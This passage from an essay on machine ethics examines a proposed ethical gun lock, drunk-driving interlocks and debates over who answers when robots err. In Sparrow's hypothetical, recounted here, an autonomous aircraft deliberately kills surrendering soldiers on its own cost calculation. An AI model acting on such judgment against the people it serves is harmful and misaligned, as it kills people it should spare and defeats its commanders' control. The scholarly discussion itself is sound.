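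The simulations are better evidence about the program's logic than about how a real gun lock would perform, because the program was given statements of who was innocent and who intended what. A real lock would have to establish these facts itself, and Arkin's governor has the same weakness. A spring 2021 press release on Newswise reports that in simulations the technology could perceive a person's intent and surroundings and block the gun in 2.3 seconds, but the paper's times are for the proofs alone. The release also quotes Bringsjord as hoping that machines which "as a matter of ironclad logic, cannot do wrong" will eventually replace some police, though such machines could still make wrong decisions if they reasoned from false facts.

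The definition of "prevents" also leaves out many gun deaths. A toddler who finds a pistol does not know that pulling the trigger will block anyone's goals. Suicide does not fit a rule about preventing *another* person's goals. The Next Web's enthusiastic *Researchers propose 'ethically correct AI' for smart guns* (2021) suggests that the lock could greatly reduce American gun deaths, which it says include about 24,000 suicides and almost 14,000 murders of adults a year. To prevent those suicides, the lock would have to rely on its list of permitted purposes and places, because the proof in the simulations would not cover suicide.

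### The objections they answer

Bringsjord and colleagues ask why the gun should enforce ethics when mass shootings are already illegal. They reply that in their logic, legal duties are the weakest kind of moral duty, so anyone who prefers a law-only version can have one. They want the gun to enforce more than the law because some countries' laws differ widely from standard Western ethical theories. But an owner whose gun refused a shot that the law allows could fairly ask who made that decision. Even within the United States, states differ on whether a person must retreat before shooting in self-defense. Voters can remove the legislators who wrote those laws, but they can't remove a gun manufacturer.

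Another objection is that criminals will use guns without the AI. The gunmen who attacked the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in 2015 had rifles bought legally in Slovakia, modified and smuggled into France. Bringsjord and colleagues reply that the AI does not have to be in the gun. In a city full of sensors, it could detect the gunmen on their way and stop them by other means. The Next Web suggests that it could lock doors, stop elevators or change traffic lights.

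The gun-rights blogger Joe Huffman, in *Quote of the day*, answers that if other systems can stop the attacker, the gun does not need an AI. This doesn't follow, since a lock might work where there are no sensors, and each could catch what the other missed. But his reply does change the proposal. The sensors would have to deal with criminals, while the locks would mostly affect people who had bought their guns legally.

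Huffman also doubts that sensors could find a single gun, given how many drugs get through vehicle searches. Recent research suggests this is still difficult. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers train AI to detect concealed handguns using Wi-Fi signals* describes a Swedish defense laboratory's system, published in October 2026, which looks for handguns by analyzing how bodies and objects distort Wi-Fi signals. Its average precision was 72.5 percent with up to four people moving around a small indoor space, and it performed poorly in unfamiliar rooms. Searching a city would be much harder, and finding a gun does not reveal what its owner intends to do with it.

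The last objection is that hackers will disable the lock. Bringsjord and colleagues propose to build the ethics into hardware that nobody can alter, as they have for robots, though they admit that the challenge needs longer discussion. Huffman compares this to putting an ethical AI on a knife. The Next Web is more confident, because the US military keeps enemies from hacking its ships and missiles. But the military wants its own weapons to stay secure, whereas a would-be murderer wants to defeat the lock on his own gun and can work on it at home for months.

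A reader of Huffman's blog asked whether the owner, the manufacturer or the government would control updates to the lock. Permanent hardware would prevent malicious updates, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting a mistake or adapting the lock to a new self-defense law.

### Reading intent and watching everyone

Bringsjord and colleagues write that an AI guarding weapons should be able to learn, for any person at any time, whether that person intends to use a weapon and whether the use is permissible. They do not describe how it would find this out, so they do not answer the objection that a machine may be unable to tell what a person intends.

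Whatever the method, the system would need a great deal of information about people who have done nothing wrong. In the El Paso example, it alerts the Rangers while the man is still driving. Texans can legally carry a rifle in a car, so the rifle alone would not justify the alert. The system would need evidence of his plans, perhaps from his messages or movements, and could pick him out only by collecting the same information about other gun owners. A lock that used only sensors in the gun would be less intrusive, but it would provide much less information about why someone had drawn the gun.

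Self-defense is the hardest case for the software to recognize. The Next Web concedes that it takes "a leap of faith" to expect it to tell a home invasion from domestic violence. In both, two people may be shouting in a house at night while one points a gun at the other. Shooting an intruder also blocks the intruder's goals, so by default the gun stays locked until the software proves that the doctrine of double effect permits the shot. If the evidence is unclear, the proof fails and the defender cannot fire.

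Several readers of Huffman's blog also argued that any added part can fail, so a smart gun can never be more reliable than the same gun without the lock. They are right, but an ordinary safety catch can also fail, and many gun owners accept it because it prevents accidents. The disagreement is over how often the lock would fail and how many lives it would save.

### Ten thousand wrongful locks

A calculation with assumed numbers shows why even an accurate detector could make many mistakes. Suppose that one readying of a gun in ten million is malicious, and that the detector errs once in a thousand cases, in either direction. In ten million readyings, it would almost certainly catch the one attacker. It would also lock about 10,000 guns whose owners meant no harm. If *p* is the share of readyings that are malicious and *e* is the error rate, then:

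wrongful locks per rightful lock = *e*(1 − *p*) / *p*(1 − *e*) ≈ 0.001 / 0.0000001 = 10,000

A detector ten times better would still produce 1,000 wrongful locks for each rightful one. For comparison, the National Institute of Justice's *A Review of Gun Safety Technologies* (2013) cites an expected failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for one fingerprint lock, and a fingerprint is much easier to read than an intention.

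Most wrongful locks would do little damage, because they would happen at shooting ranges or on hunting trips, where an annoyed owner could try again. A supporter could reasonably accept thousands of them to prevent one massacre. But the detector would probably be more likely to make a mistake when a locked gun could get the owner killed, because a gun aimed at an intruder looks much more like a murder than a gun aimed at a paper target does.

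Limiting the lock to certain places would reduce the proportion of wrongful locks. If one in a hundred instances of someone readying a gun in a store parking lot were malicious, again an assumed figure, the same detector would produce only about one wrongful lock for every ten rightful ones. The El Paso example already depends partly on place, since a shopper has almost no legitimate reason to ready a rifle outside a Walmart. A gun with a GPS receiver and a map could enforce a ban there without any ethical reasoning. It would need judgment only when someone in the parking lot had to defend themselves.

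### The smart guns on sale in 2026

Nobody appears to sell a gun that judges its user's purpose. Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026) found three smart guns on sale in the United States in June 2026, all from small companies:

| Gun | How it recognizes its user | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Biofire Smart Gun | Fingerprint and face | From $1,499 |
| Lodestar LNK9 | Fingerprint, PIN code and Bluetooth | $994.99 |
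| Free State Firearms Sentry | Radio tag in a ring | $1,895 to $3,495 |

All three check who is holding the gun but not why. They could stop a toddler or a thief, but would fire for a murderer who had bought the gun himself. They would also fire for an owner who meant to commit suicide, as the president of Colorado Ceasefire points out in Biometric Update's *Biofire will avoid triggering regulation as biometric smart gun reaches pre-orders*.

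Even this simpler task has been difficult. WHYY's *The first smart gun with facial and fingerprint recognition* describes a test in which Biofire's gun fired for the company's founder, Kai Kloepfer, and stayed locked for a reporter. But Verdict reports that in another demonstration, a prototype twice failed to fire for the right user, which Kloepfer blamed on pre-production parts. Biofire shipped its first guns to customers in August 2024. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board approved the gun for sale that December, but it says no smart gun has yet proved broadly reliable and worries that owners who trust the lock will leave their guns lying around.

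Biofire itself opposes laws that would make smart guns compulsory. It argues that New Jersey's former mandate held the technology back. The Maryland board finds some support for this, because progress sped up at about the time New Jersey repealed the mandate. The timing is weak evidence, because fingerprint and face recognition also improved in those years. Under New Jersey's milder current rule, approved models must be available for purchase once the state has approved a smart gun, according to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission (PHAC)*.

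### The woman whose car will not start

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object to machines that overrule their users, even when the machine's information is correct. They imagine a couple drinking at home when an argument turns violent. The woman runs to her car, but its breathalyzer detects alcohol and the car will not start. A strict rule against drinking and driving would keep her there. A program that weighed consequences might let her go, and she might then crash and hurt two other people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that the right answer depends on context, and that machines built to prevent misuse can restrict human autonomy.

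But the car in their story has no ethics software. It only compares a measurement with a limit, which makes it an implicit agent on Moor's scale. The case therefore counts at least as much against ordinary safety locks, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins generally prefer. A car with some moral reasoning could in principle treat the woman's danger as a reason to start.

The machine ethicists disagree among themselves in their joint reply. Its lead author, Adam Poulsen, would never make a breathalyzer an artificial moral agent, because its main purpose is safety and a machine that deliberated might choose something harmful. But with a simple breathalyzer, as with the pill timer, the designers make the decision in advance, and they have decided against the woman. This could still be the best policy if drunk drivers kill many more people than such a lock would strand in danger.

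Erica Neely, a philosopher who also co-wrote the reply, calls preventing misuse "a pretty bad reason" to build moral machines. She notes that people can drop heavy objects out of windows, yet nobody demands that all objects be light. She thinks the right behavior depends on what the machine is for and what its user has agreed to. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether a robot should fetch an elderly person a fourth glass of wine. Neely answers that a robot that merely extends its owner's reach, like a mechanical grabber, should fetch it. A care robot should probably refuse if the person has accepted it as a guardian of their health, but perhaps not if the person is dying and the wine would be a comfort. The Andersons would treat the wine like a refused dose of medicine, and would have the robot take account of a doctor's warning, such as one about a dangerous interaction with a drug.

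Consent works well for the wine, because the drinker bears most of the risk, but it cannot settle the case of the gun or the car, which endanger other people. Nobody has a right to shoot shoppers, so a lock that stopped only murderers would take away no freedom worth protecting. The autonomy objection to the gun lock therefore applies mostly when the lock mistakenly stops a legitimate user.

In the woman's case, a car might avoid the worst mistake without assessing her story. It could offer an emergency mode that starts the engine, limits the speed and calls the police. She would get away, and the police would soon reach a drunk driver who used the mode dishonestly. A car that simply accepted a claim of domestic violence would be easier to fool. Alan Winfield similarly warns in the joint reply that people could trick an ethical robot into misbehaving.

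### The American rule on impaired driving

Bringsjord and colleagues end their paper by proposing a lock for cars as well. They write that AI could already shut down a car when it detects that the driver is drunk, for example above a blood alcohol level of 0.08. In November 2021, Congress passed a law directing the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require something similar in new passenger cars. The cars would have to detect impaired drivers "passively", without the driver having to do anything, and then prevent or limit driving. The agency had three years to issue the rule, with a possible extension of up to three more.

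NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, explains why there was still no rule. No system in production cars could passively measure whether a driver had reached the 0.08 blood-alcohol limit, and error rates near that limit were unacceptably high. The *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) from Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), a campaign group, maintains that passive technology already exists. Prototypes exist, and some states are testing breath sensors in their own vehicles, but these still need the driver to direct a breath at them. NHTSA says ordinary breathalyzer locks are effective for people with drunk-driving convictions, but they are not passive.

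The agency makes its own base-rate argument. Americans take about 227 billion driving trips a year, and it warns that even 99.9 percent accuracy could mean "millions to tens of millions" of errors. One error per thousand trips would in fact be about 227 million errors a year. The report also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020, so there would be nearly two wrongful stops for each rightful one. That ratio is thousands of times better than the one in the gun example, because drunk driving is much more common than murder. The possible benefit is also large, since 12,429 people died in 2023 in crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol level at or above 0.08.

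The House rejected an attempt to block funding for the requirement in January 2026, according to The Dallas Express' *Ready for your next car to decide if you're too impaired*. The Blaze's opinion column *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026) reports that NHTSA had still not formally proposed a rule by late October. The agency was also studying what a car should do after it detects a drunk driver, since stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash. The law's wording allows a car to limit driving instead of preventing it, so a car could have an emergency mode like the one the woman would need.

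## The liability objection: who answers when the machine judges wrongly

A robot that decides when to tell a doctor about a refused dose will sometimes decide wrongly. Suppose a care robot starts with rules like those of the Andersons' Nao, and its maker lets it adjust when it gives reminders, based on experience. Over several weeks it learns that one patient usually takes her heart drug after the third reminder, and that early reports to the doctor achieve nothing. One morning she refuses again. The robot waits, as it has learned to do, and she has a stroke before it reports the refusal. A nurse would probably have called the doctor sooner.

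Her family will want to know who is to blame and who will pay. The liability objection is that perhaps nobody can fairly be held responsible, so people should keep such decisions for themselves.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Andreas Matthias named the problem in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose. An operating manual passes control of a machine from its manufacturer to its user by explaining what the machine will do. The user is responsible if a candle burns down a house in ordinary use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because no user expects that.

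A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that learns that galloping saves its battery, gallops through an apartment and injures a child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it. The accident is not an ordinary defect either, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines, so he asks for new moral and legal practices rather than a ban.

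Matthias's argument applies to some ethical-control systems more than others. People can read and correct explicit rules, but they can find out what a neural network has learned only by testing it. The Andersons' original Nao had a fixed, readable principle, so its makers could check beforehand how it would respond to a refusal. The robot in the stroke example changes its own timing on the ward, which is the situation he describes.

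Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turns the gap into a case against a whole class of weapons. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and are trying to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

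1. An army may use a type of weapon only if someone can normally answer for the deaths it causes.
2. People cannot fairly answer for actions that they could neither control nor predict.
3. The programmers of an autonomous weapon can neither control nor predict its choices.
4. The officer who sends it into battle does not control its choices either.
5. The machine cannot answer for them, because it cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.
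6. Therefore nobody can fairly answer for the deaths, and no army may use the weapon.

Sparrow defends the opening premise as the least an army owes its enemies. He argues that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives deserve to know who killed them and why. Some deaths in war will still be accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he thinks a weapon that typically causes such deaths is unacceptable.

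Sparrow accepts that negligent programmers would be to blame. But careful programmers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, and they have no more control over a machine that learns than parents have over grown children. Armies prefer to blame the commanding officer, who accepts a similar risk when firing artillery that may miss. Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer would be held responsible for another agent's decision.

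An army could lock up or destroy the machine, but he does not count this as punishment unless the machine suffers in a way that people find morally compelling. A machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too young to be held responsible. An army could still hold the commanding officer responsible for whatever the machine does. Arkin's responsibility advisor comes close to this by having the operator sign by name before a mission. Sparrow would reply that a signature gives the operator no more control over the machine. He concludes that using the weapon is unfair either to the people it kills or to the officer who takes the blame.

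### Accepting a level of risk

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, answer with Sparrow's own comparison to child soldiers. They hold that Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began in Uganda, and the adults who helped him arm children are clearly responsible for the killings those children committed. Giving a weapon to someone who is not competent to use it is negligent, just as it is negligent to hand a learner the car keys and stay at home. An army is likewise negligent if it deploys a robot whose judgment is not quite good enough.

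Even a robot that was deployed with care and passed every reasonable test may kill the wrong person. Simpson and Müller reject the premise that someone must then be to blame. They borrow from engineering the idea of a tolerance level, which is how reliable a product ought to be, given what it costs, what it is good for and who bears the risk. If a bridge collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and if it collapses under a seven-ton truck despite a posted limit of five tons, the driver is to blame. But nobody is to blame if a sound bridge falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, because the money needed to make it stronger could do more good elsewhere.

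For weapons, they set two conditions. An attacking army may use robots only if an enemy civilian's risk of unjust death is lower than it would be with an all-human army, and only if that risk is as low as technology allows. Robots that meet both conditions will still kill some civilians, and nobody will be to blame for those deaths.

The obvious complaint is that the army protects its own soldiers by exposing foreign civilians to its machines. Simpson and Müller reply with a comparison, partly taken from the philosopher James Lenman, of policies for 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death:

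| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Cut everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Cut most people's risk and raise the rest | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Cut everyone's risk unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |

Raising a million people's risk fivefold is objectionable even though it would save more lives than the equal cut. The unequal cut leaves nobody worse off, and robots that satisfy *r*₂ < *r*₁ resemble it because soldiers gain most but civilians also gain.

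The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* objects that the same reasoning would excuse human soldiers. Suppose an army trains a battalion so well that it endangers fewer civilians than any before it, and one of its soldiers then commits a war crime. The battalion's good record does not settle whether that soldier deserves punishment. The objection is fair if a robot chooses as a soldier does. It is weak for machines that are more like bridges, and the article accepts that the engineering approach is adequate for near-future weapons.

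In the case of the stroke, Simpson and Müller would ask whether patients are safer with the robot than without it, and whether its maker could feasibly have made it safer. If patients are safer and the maker could not feasibly have done better, nobody is to blame. The maker might still owe the family compensation, as they say a company might if it sells a useful malaria drug knowing that it makes a few patients hallucinate. To answer the first question, the hospital would need to know how often nurses miss the same warning signs.

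### The people behind the machine

Other replies deny that the machine acts alone. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible because he planned the robbery and supervises it. Nyholm thinks people are in a similar position with today's self-driving cars and military robots, because they set the goals, watch the results and can stop or update the machine. He adds that unpredictability alone is no excuse, since someone who switches on a dangerous device that acts at random is responsible for the harm it does.

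To find out which people are most responsible, Nyholm would ask:

- who supervises the machine
- who can start it, take over from it or stop it
- whose preferences it follows
- who is best placed to observe what it does
- who understands, at least in outline, how it works

The answers differ from case to case. In February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. The answers to Nyholm's questions suggest that its engineers were responsible, because they were monitoring and updating the car. That May, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man in the car. Tesla maintained that the customer is always in control and responsible. Nyholm finds this reasonable if the driver really is supervising.

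For the stroke, the questions point mainly to the robot's maker, which understands how the timing changes and can update it, but also to the hospital, which could have checked the robot's records or switched it off. The doctor entered the figures for the drug but could not see that the robot had begun to wait longer. Nyholm admits that dividing responsibility is very hard when the owner and the manufacturer are not working together. In *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, de Jong (2019) replies that worries about gaps are therefore still justified. Knowing that some people are responsible does little for the family if nobody can work out which people they are.

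The Andersons blame the people who design and build the machine. *The ethics of designing artificial agents* (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2008) similarly holds that designers keep strong moral responsibility even for a machine that can rewrite all of its own rules. Matthias would call this unfair to a designer who did everything right. But the maker of the care robot could have let it learn when to give reminders and still set a fixed limit on how long it could wait before calling the doctor. Although the stroke that morning was unpredictable, anyone could have predicted that a robot without that limit would sometimes wait too long.

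In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014), Deborah Johnson argues that talk of a responsibility gap misunderstands how technology develops. Whether anybody answers for a machine depends on what people decide as they design, test and release it, and they can always decide to assign responsibility. She describes several replies that don't require people to have control over a machine to be responsible for it. Some rely on strict liability, under which a person must pay for harm even without being at fault, and others on engineers' professional duty to answer for what they make. In *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008), Johnson and Miller demand that people describe computer systems in ways that keep them tied to the humans who create and deploy them. On this view, even calling the care robot an "agent" is risky, because it draws attention away from the company that sold it.

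Two replies are aimed specifically at Sparrow. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* assigns responsibility through the military chain of command, which already divides it among people who each control only part of an operation. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects as incoherent the idea of a weapon that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them, and holds people responsible if the weapon does not make such decisions. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers is a good answer to this, because a ten-year-old can make a decision without being fully responsible for it. The comparison does not establish that any present machine is as independent as a ten-year-old, and Sparrow himself thought that none came close.

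### Sharing the cost among users

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) distinguish paying for harm from being blamed for it. They accept that it is wrong to blame people for what they could not prevent. German drivers had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometers between 2005 and 2009. If self-driving cars do better, few passengers could stay alert for the rare moment when they need to take over. It would be a kind of defamation for the state to declare such a passenger guilty of a death.

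Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also reject making each owner pay for their own car's accidents. Everyone who uses a self-driving car imposes much the same risk on other people, and the owner whose car hits someone is merely unlucky. So all users should share the cost, through a tax or compulsory insurance that could depend partly on distance driven. The two would limit manufacturers' liability enough to keep companies developing cars that save lives, but not remove it, because it gives companies a reason to make the cars safer.

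In the stroke case, every hospital that uses such robots would pay into a fund that would compensate the family. This would be quick, and nobody would have to reconstruct what the robot had learned. But a hospital that never checked its robot's records might pay no more than one that checked them daily, and the family would have no one to blame. An insurer could correct the first problem by charging careless hospitals more, as car insurers do with careless drivers.

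### When money is not enough

John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, thinks the law can close the compensation gap fairly easily, with strict liability or insurance funds, but he is more concerned about punishment. Experiments suggest that people want wrongdoers to suffer in proportion to their guilt, and will punish them even when doing so leaves them worse off. As robots do more work, they will cause more harm. But robots lack the mental states that guilt requires, and their makers may have been neither reckless nor grossly negligent. In such cases, people will look for someone who deserves punishment and find nobody. Danaher calls this the retribution gap.

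He worries that they will pick a scapegoat, perhaps a programmer. He also warns that companies could exploit the way people assign blame. In one study he cites, people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy. Another found that people held robots more responsible the more human the robots looked. A company that wanted to escape blame would therefore have reason to sell robots that seem human and independent. An ethics module might also help it escape blame, because "the robot decided" sounds more plausible when the robot is supposed to have moral judgment.

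One way to close the gap is to make senior managers answer for their company's robots, as commanders answer for their troops. Danaher thinks this might work if the rule were clear in advance. Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024) describe a related proposal to extend companies' criminal responsibility to harm caused by AI devices. Danaher doubts that punishing a company satisfies people, who after the 2008 financial crisis wanted individual bankers punished as well as banks fined.

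*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) argues that the intuitions behind the desire for retribution are unreliable. That would be a good reason not to jail a blameless programmer, though it would probably not console the patient's family.

The Gradient proposes punishing the robot itself, and so rejects Sparrow's premise that a machine must suffer to be punishable. It describes a future military robot with "machine guilt", a state that registers a wrong action and its seriousness, and makes the robot revise its judgments. If people punish one another to deter, educate or express condemnation, punishing such a robot could serve the same purposes. The paper cites an experiment in which a robot named Robovie wrongly told players that they had lost a game, and 65 percent of them held it at least partly accountable.

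If the hospital punished the care robot, the robot might learn to call the doctor sooner. But a software update could do the same, and The Gradient concedes that designers could make punishment unnecessary by having the robot respond to criticism alone. The only remaining reason to punish the robot would be to show the family that the hospital takes the stroke seriously, and a manager could do that better in person.

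### European law: from electronic persons to defective products

In a resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with harm caused by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The most controversial was to eventually give the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause.

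More than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics objected to the proposal in an open letter to the Commission in April 2018, arguing that it overestimated what robots could do. They also rejected the comparison with companies, which are legal persons but have human beings directing them. Somebody would also have to provide the money for an electronic person to pay damages. If the care robot were a legal person with a small bank account, the family's claim could empty the account and the maker might owe nothing more. The Parliament dropped the idea in a resolution of October 2020, which affirmed that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

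In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system and, in some cases, presume that the company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In its February 2025 work programme, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A claim that a hospital supervised its robot carelessly therefore still depends on each country's law.

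Claims against the maker are about to become easier. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it requires a victim to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

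The directive also addresses Matthias's problem. When judges decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm this causes. In the stroke case, the family could sue the maker without showing that anyone had foreseen the longer wait. They would still have to persuade the court that patients are entitled to expect an earlier call to the doctor. They could claim only compensation, so the retribution gap would remain.

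### Two companies that blamed someone else

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia considered a defense that treated a chatbot as something close to an electronic person. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. As the tribunal summarized the defense, the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this defense, found the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay Moffatt.

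*Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A driver using Autopilot dropped his phone and reached down for it. His car went through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla blamed the driver. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

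The jury divided responsibility much as Nyholm recommends, between the person who was supposed to supervise the system and the company that designed it. The punitive damages also suggest that a court can sometimes satisfy the wish for retribution, if a jury finds serious fault in the company's own conduct. Neither case involved a machine with an ethics module or a company that had taken all reasonable care, but they do show that judges and juries are willing to consider whether the company is responsible for what its machine does.

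### Whether an ethics module adds to its maker's liability

An ethics module can expose its maker to liability by turning a split-second reaction into a decision made in advance. *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice* considers the driver of a full school bus who deliberately runs over a pedestrian to avoid a crash that would kill all the passengers. This is unlawful, though a court may excuse the driver. Most drivers in such situations react by reflex, and prosecution is unlikely unless their own negligence led to the danger. A programmer who writes the same choice into software has plenty of time and is in no danger, so it is hard to see what would excuse the programmer. Formosa and Ryan's imaginary car, which swerves toward the smaller number of pedestrians, could get its programmer into more legal trouble in Germany than a car that simply brakes.

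The module also records the trade-offs its designers accepted. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, who want to limit manufacturers' liability, make an exception for cases like the Ford Pinto, which Ford sold despite knowing of major safety defects that it considered too expensive to fix. The care robot's software contains a number for the harm of a missed dose and another for the patient's autonomy. A lawyer for the family could present these numbers as a decision to risk her life, even if the designers had weighed them carefully with her doctor.

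Marketing also matters, because under the new European directive a product's presentation affects how much safety people are entitled to expect. If the whole purpose of a product is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, its failure to do so also counts toward a finding that it is defective. A company that sells an "ethical" robot that looks after its patients' welfare exposes itself to both arguments. The company would reduce its legal risk by following Amanda Sharkey's advice and calling the robot safe, and reduce it further by calling it a reminder system.

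On the other hand, a module that works will prevent harm, such as a stroke, that the company might otherwise have to pay for. A readable set of rules can also help in court. The Andersons' software can show how it compared two actions, whereas the maker of an unexplained neural network may face a presumption that its product was defective. If ethics modules become common and effective, a robot without one might count as defective, as a new car without seat belts would. No published claims data yet show which of these effects is larger.

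Liability could also distort what the module decides. The European directive compensates death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not an invasion of privacy alone. The maker may owe a large sum if the care robot calls the doctor too late, but if the robot reports a competent patient's harmless refusal against her wishes, she has no claim under the directive and would have to rely on privacy law. The maker therefore has a financial reason to set the robot to report early and often, whatever weight the Andersons' principle gives to the patient's autonomy.

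The ethical gun lock would give its maker the opposite incentive, at least in the United States. A 2005 federal law protects gun manufacturers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, but it allows claims over injuries caused by a defect. If the lock failed to stop a murderer, the law would probably treat the murderer's deliberate shot as the only cause of the death. If the lock stopped a homeowner from shooting an armed intruder, the homeowner or a surviving relative could sue over the lock. A manufacturer that wanted to avoid lawsuits would therefore design the lock to stay unlocked in uncertain cases.

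## The moral-agency objection: machines cannot make moral decisions

Several philosophers think that the care robot did not make a moral decision when it waited, and that no machine could make one. In their view, a moral decision requires something that programs lack, such as feelings, freedom or a life of one's own. A court could decide who must pay for the patient's stroke without considering whether they are right.

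The practical consequences depend on what these critics think machines cannot do. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, distinguishes full moral agents from more limited "functionally moral systems" and points out that critics often leave unclear which they consider impossible. If only full moral agency is impossible, a hospital can keep using Nao and stop calling it a moral agent. If machines cannot even do the right thing reliably, the hospital has a reason to keep Nao off the ward.

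### Feeling, freedom and remorse

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) concludes that a zombie could not be a moral agent. It would give to charity, protect vulnerable people and sometimes insult them, but it would never feel guilt or sympathy. She also concludes that today's algorithms resemble zombies in the tasks they perform.

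Véliz argues that a moral agent must be responsible for what it does, so it must be able to act for moral reasons. To treat someone's pain as a reason, it must understand pain, and to understand pain it must have felt some. It need not have felt every kind, since someone who has never given birth can sympathize with a woman in labor. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason.

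Véliz writes that for a machine that feels nothing, values are "items on a list", perhaps ranked by a number. This almost literally describes Nao, whose program gives each of its three duties a score. Véliz therefore rejects Moor's distinction between explicit and full ethical agents. She thinks only something that can feel can identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately.

The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders avoid the question of whether machines can feel by defining agency through behavior. A system is an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without a prompt, and can learn new rules for doing so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They call such an agent accountable, as the source of the harm, but not responsible, because responsibility requires the right mental states. Véliz replies that nobody can identify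 a moral agent without also judging whether it can deserve praise or blame. By Floridi and Sanders's definition, a robot dog that learned to gallop and knocked over a child would be a moral agent. That definition may help a regulator decide which machines to watch, but it does not answer Véliz's objection, which concerns whether the machine can deserve praise or blame.

Semler (2025) replies more directly in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. Semler keeps a demanding definition, under which a moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility, and argues that none of the necessary abilities requires consciousness. Acting intentionally takes beliefs and desires, and a person can believe that Switzerland is a country without feeling anything. A being that had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain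 affects what people do. People also understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though nobody knows what its suffering is like.

However, the being that has never felt pain is imaginary. Semler acknowledges that the people in such examples are generally conscious and lack only particular experiences, which fits Véliz's view. Semler also concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. Semler intends the argument to shift the burden of proof to those who think feeling is necessary.

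Véliz takes psychopaths as evidence that intelligence is not enough for moral agency, because they can be highly intelligent but show little remorse or sympathy. Semler answers that they may be moral agents who behave badly, or that their trouble may come from poor self-control. Psychopaths are a weak test of either view, because they feel pain and pleasure of their own.

Véliz also wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, because people can only program it. Language models have weakened this point, because a user can explain in plain English that an answer ignores a patient's wishes, and the model will often revise the answer. Véliz could reply that nothing matters to the model before or after the change. But a hospital choosing a robot would still have reason to prefer one that people can correct this way.

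Johnson, in *Computer systems*, argues from freedom instead of feeling. She lists five conditions that behavior must meet to count as an action open to moral judgment:

- The agent has mental states, including an intention to act.
- The agent does something outwardly.
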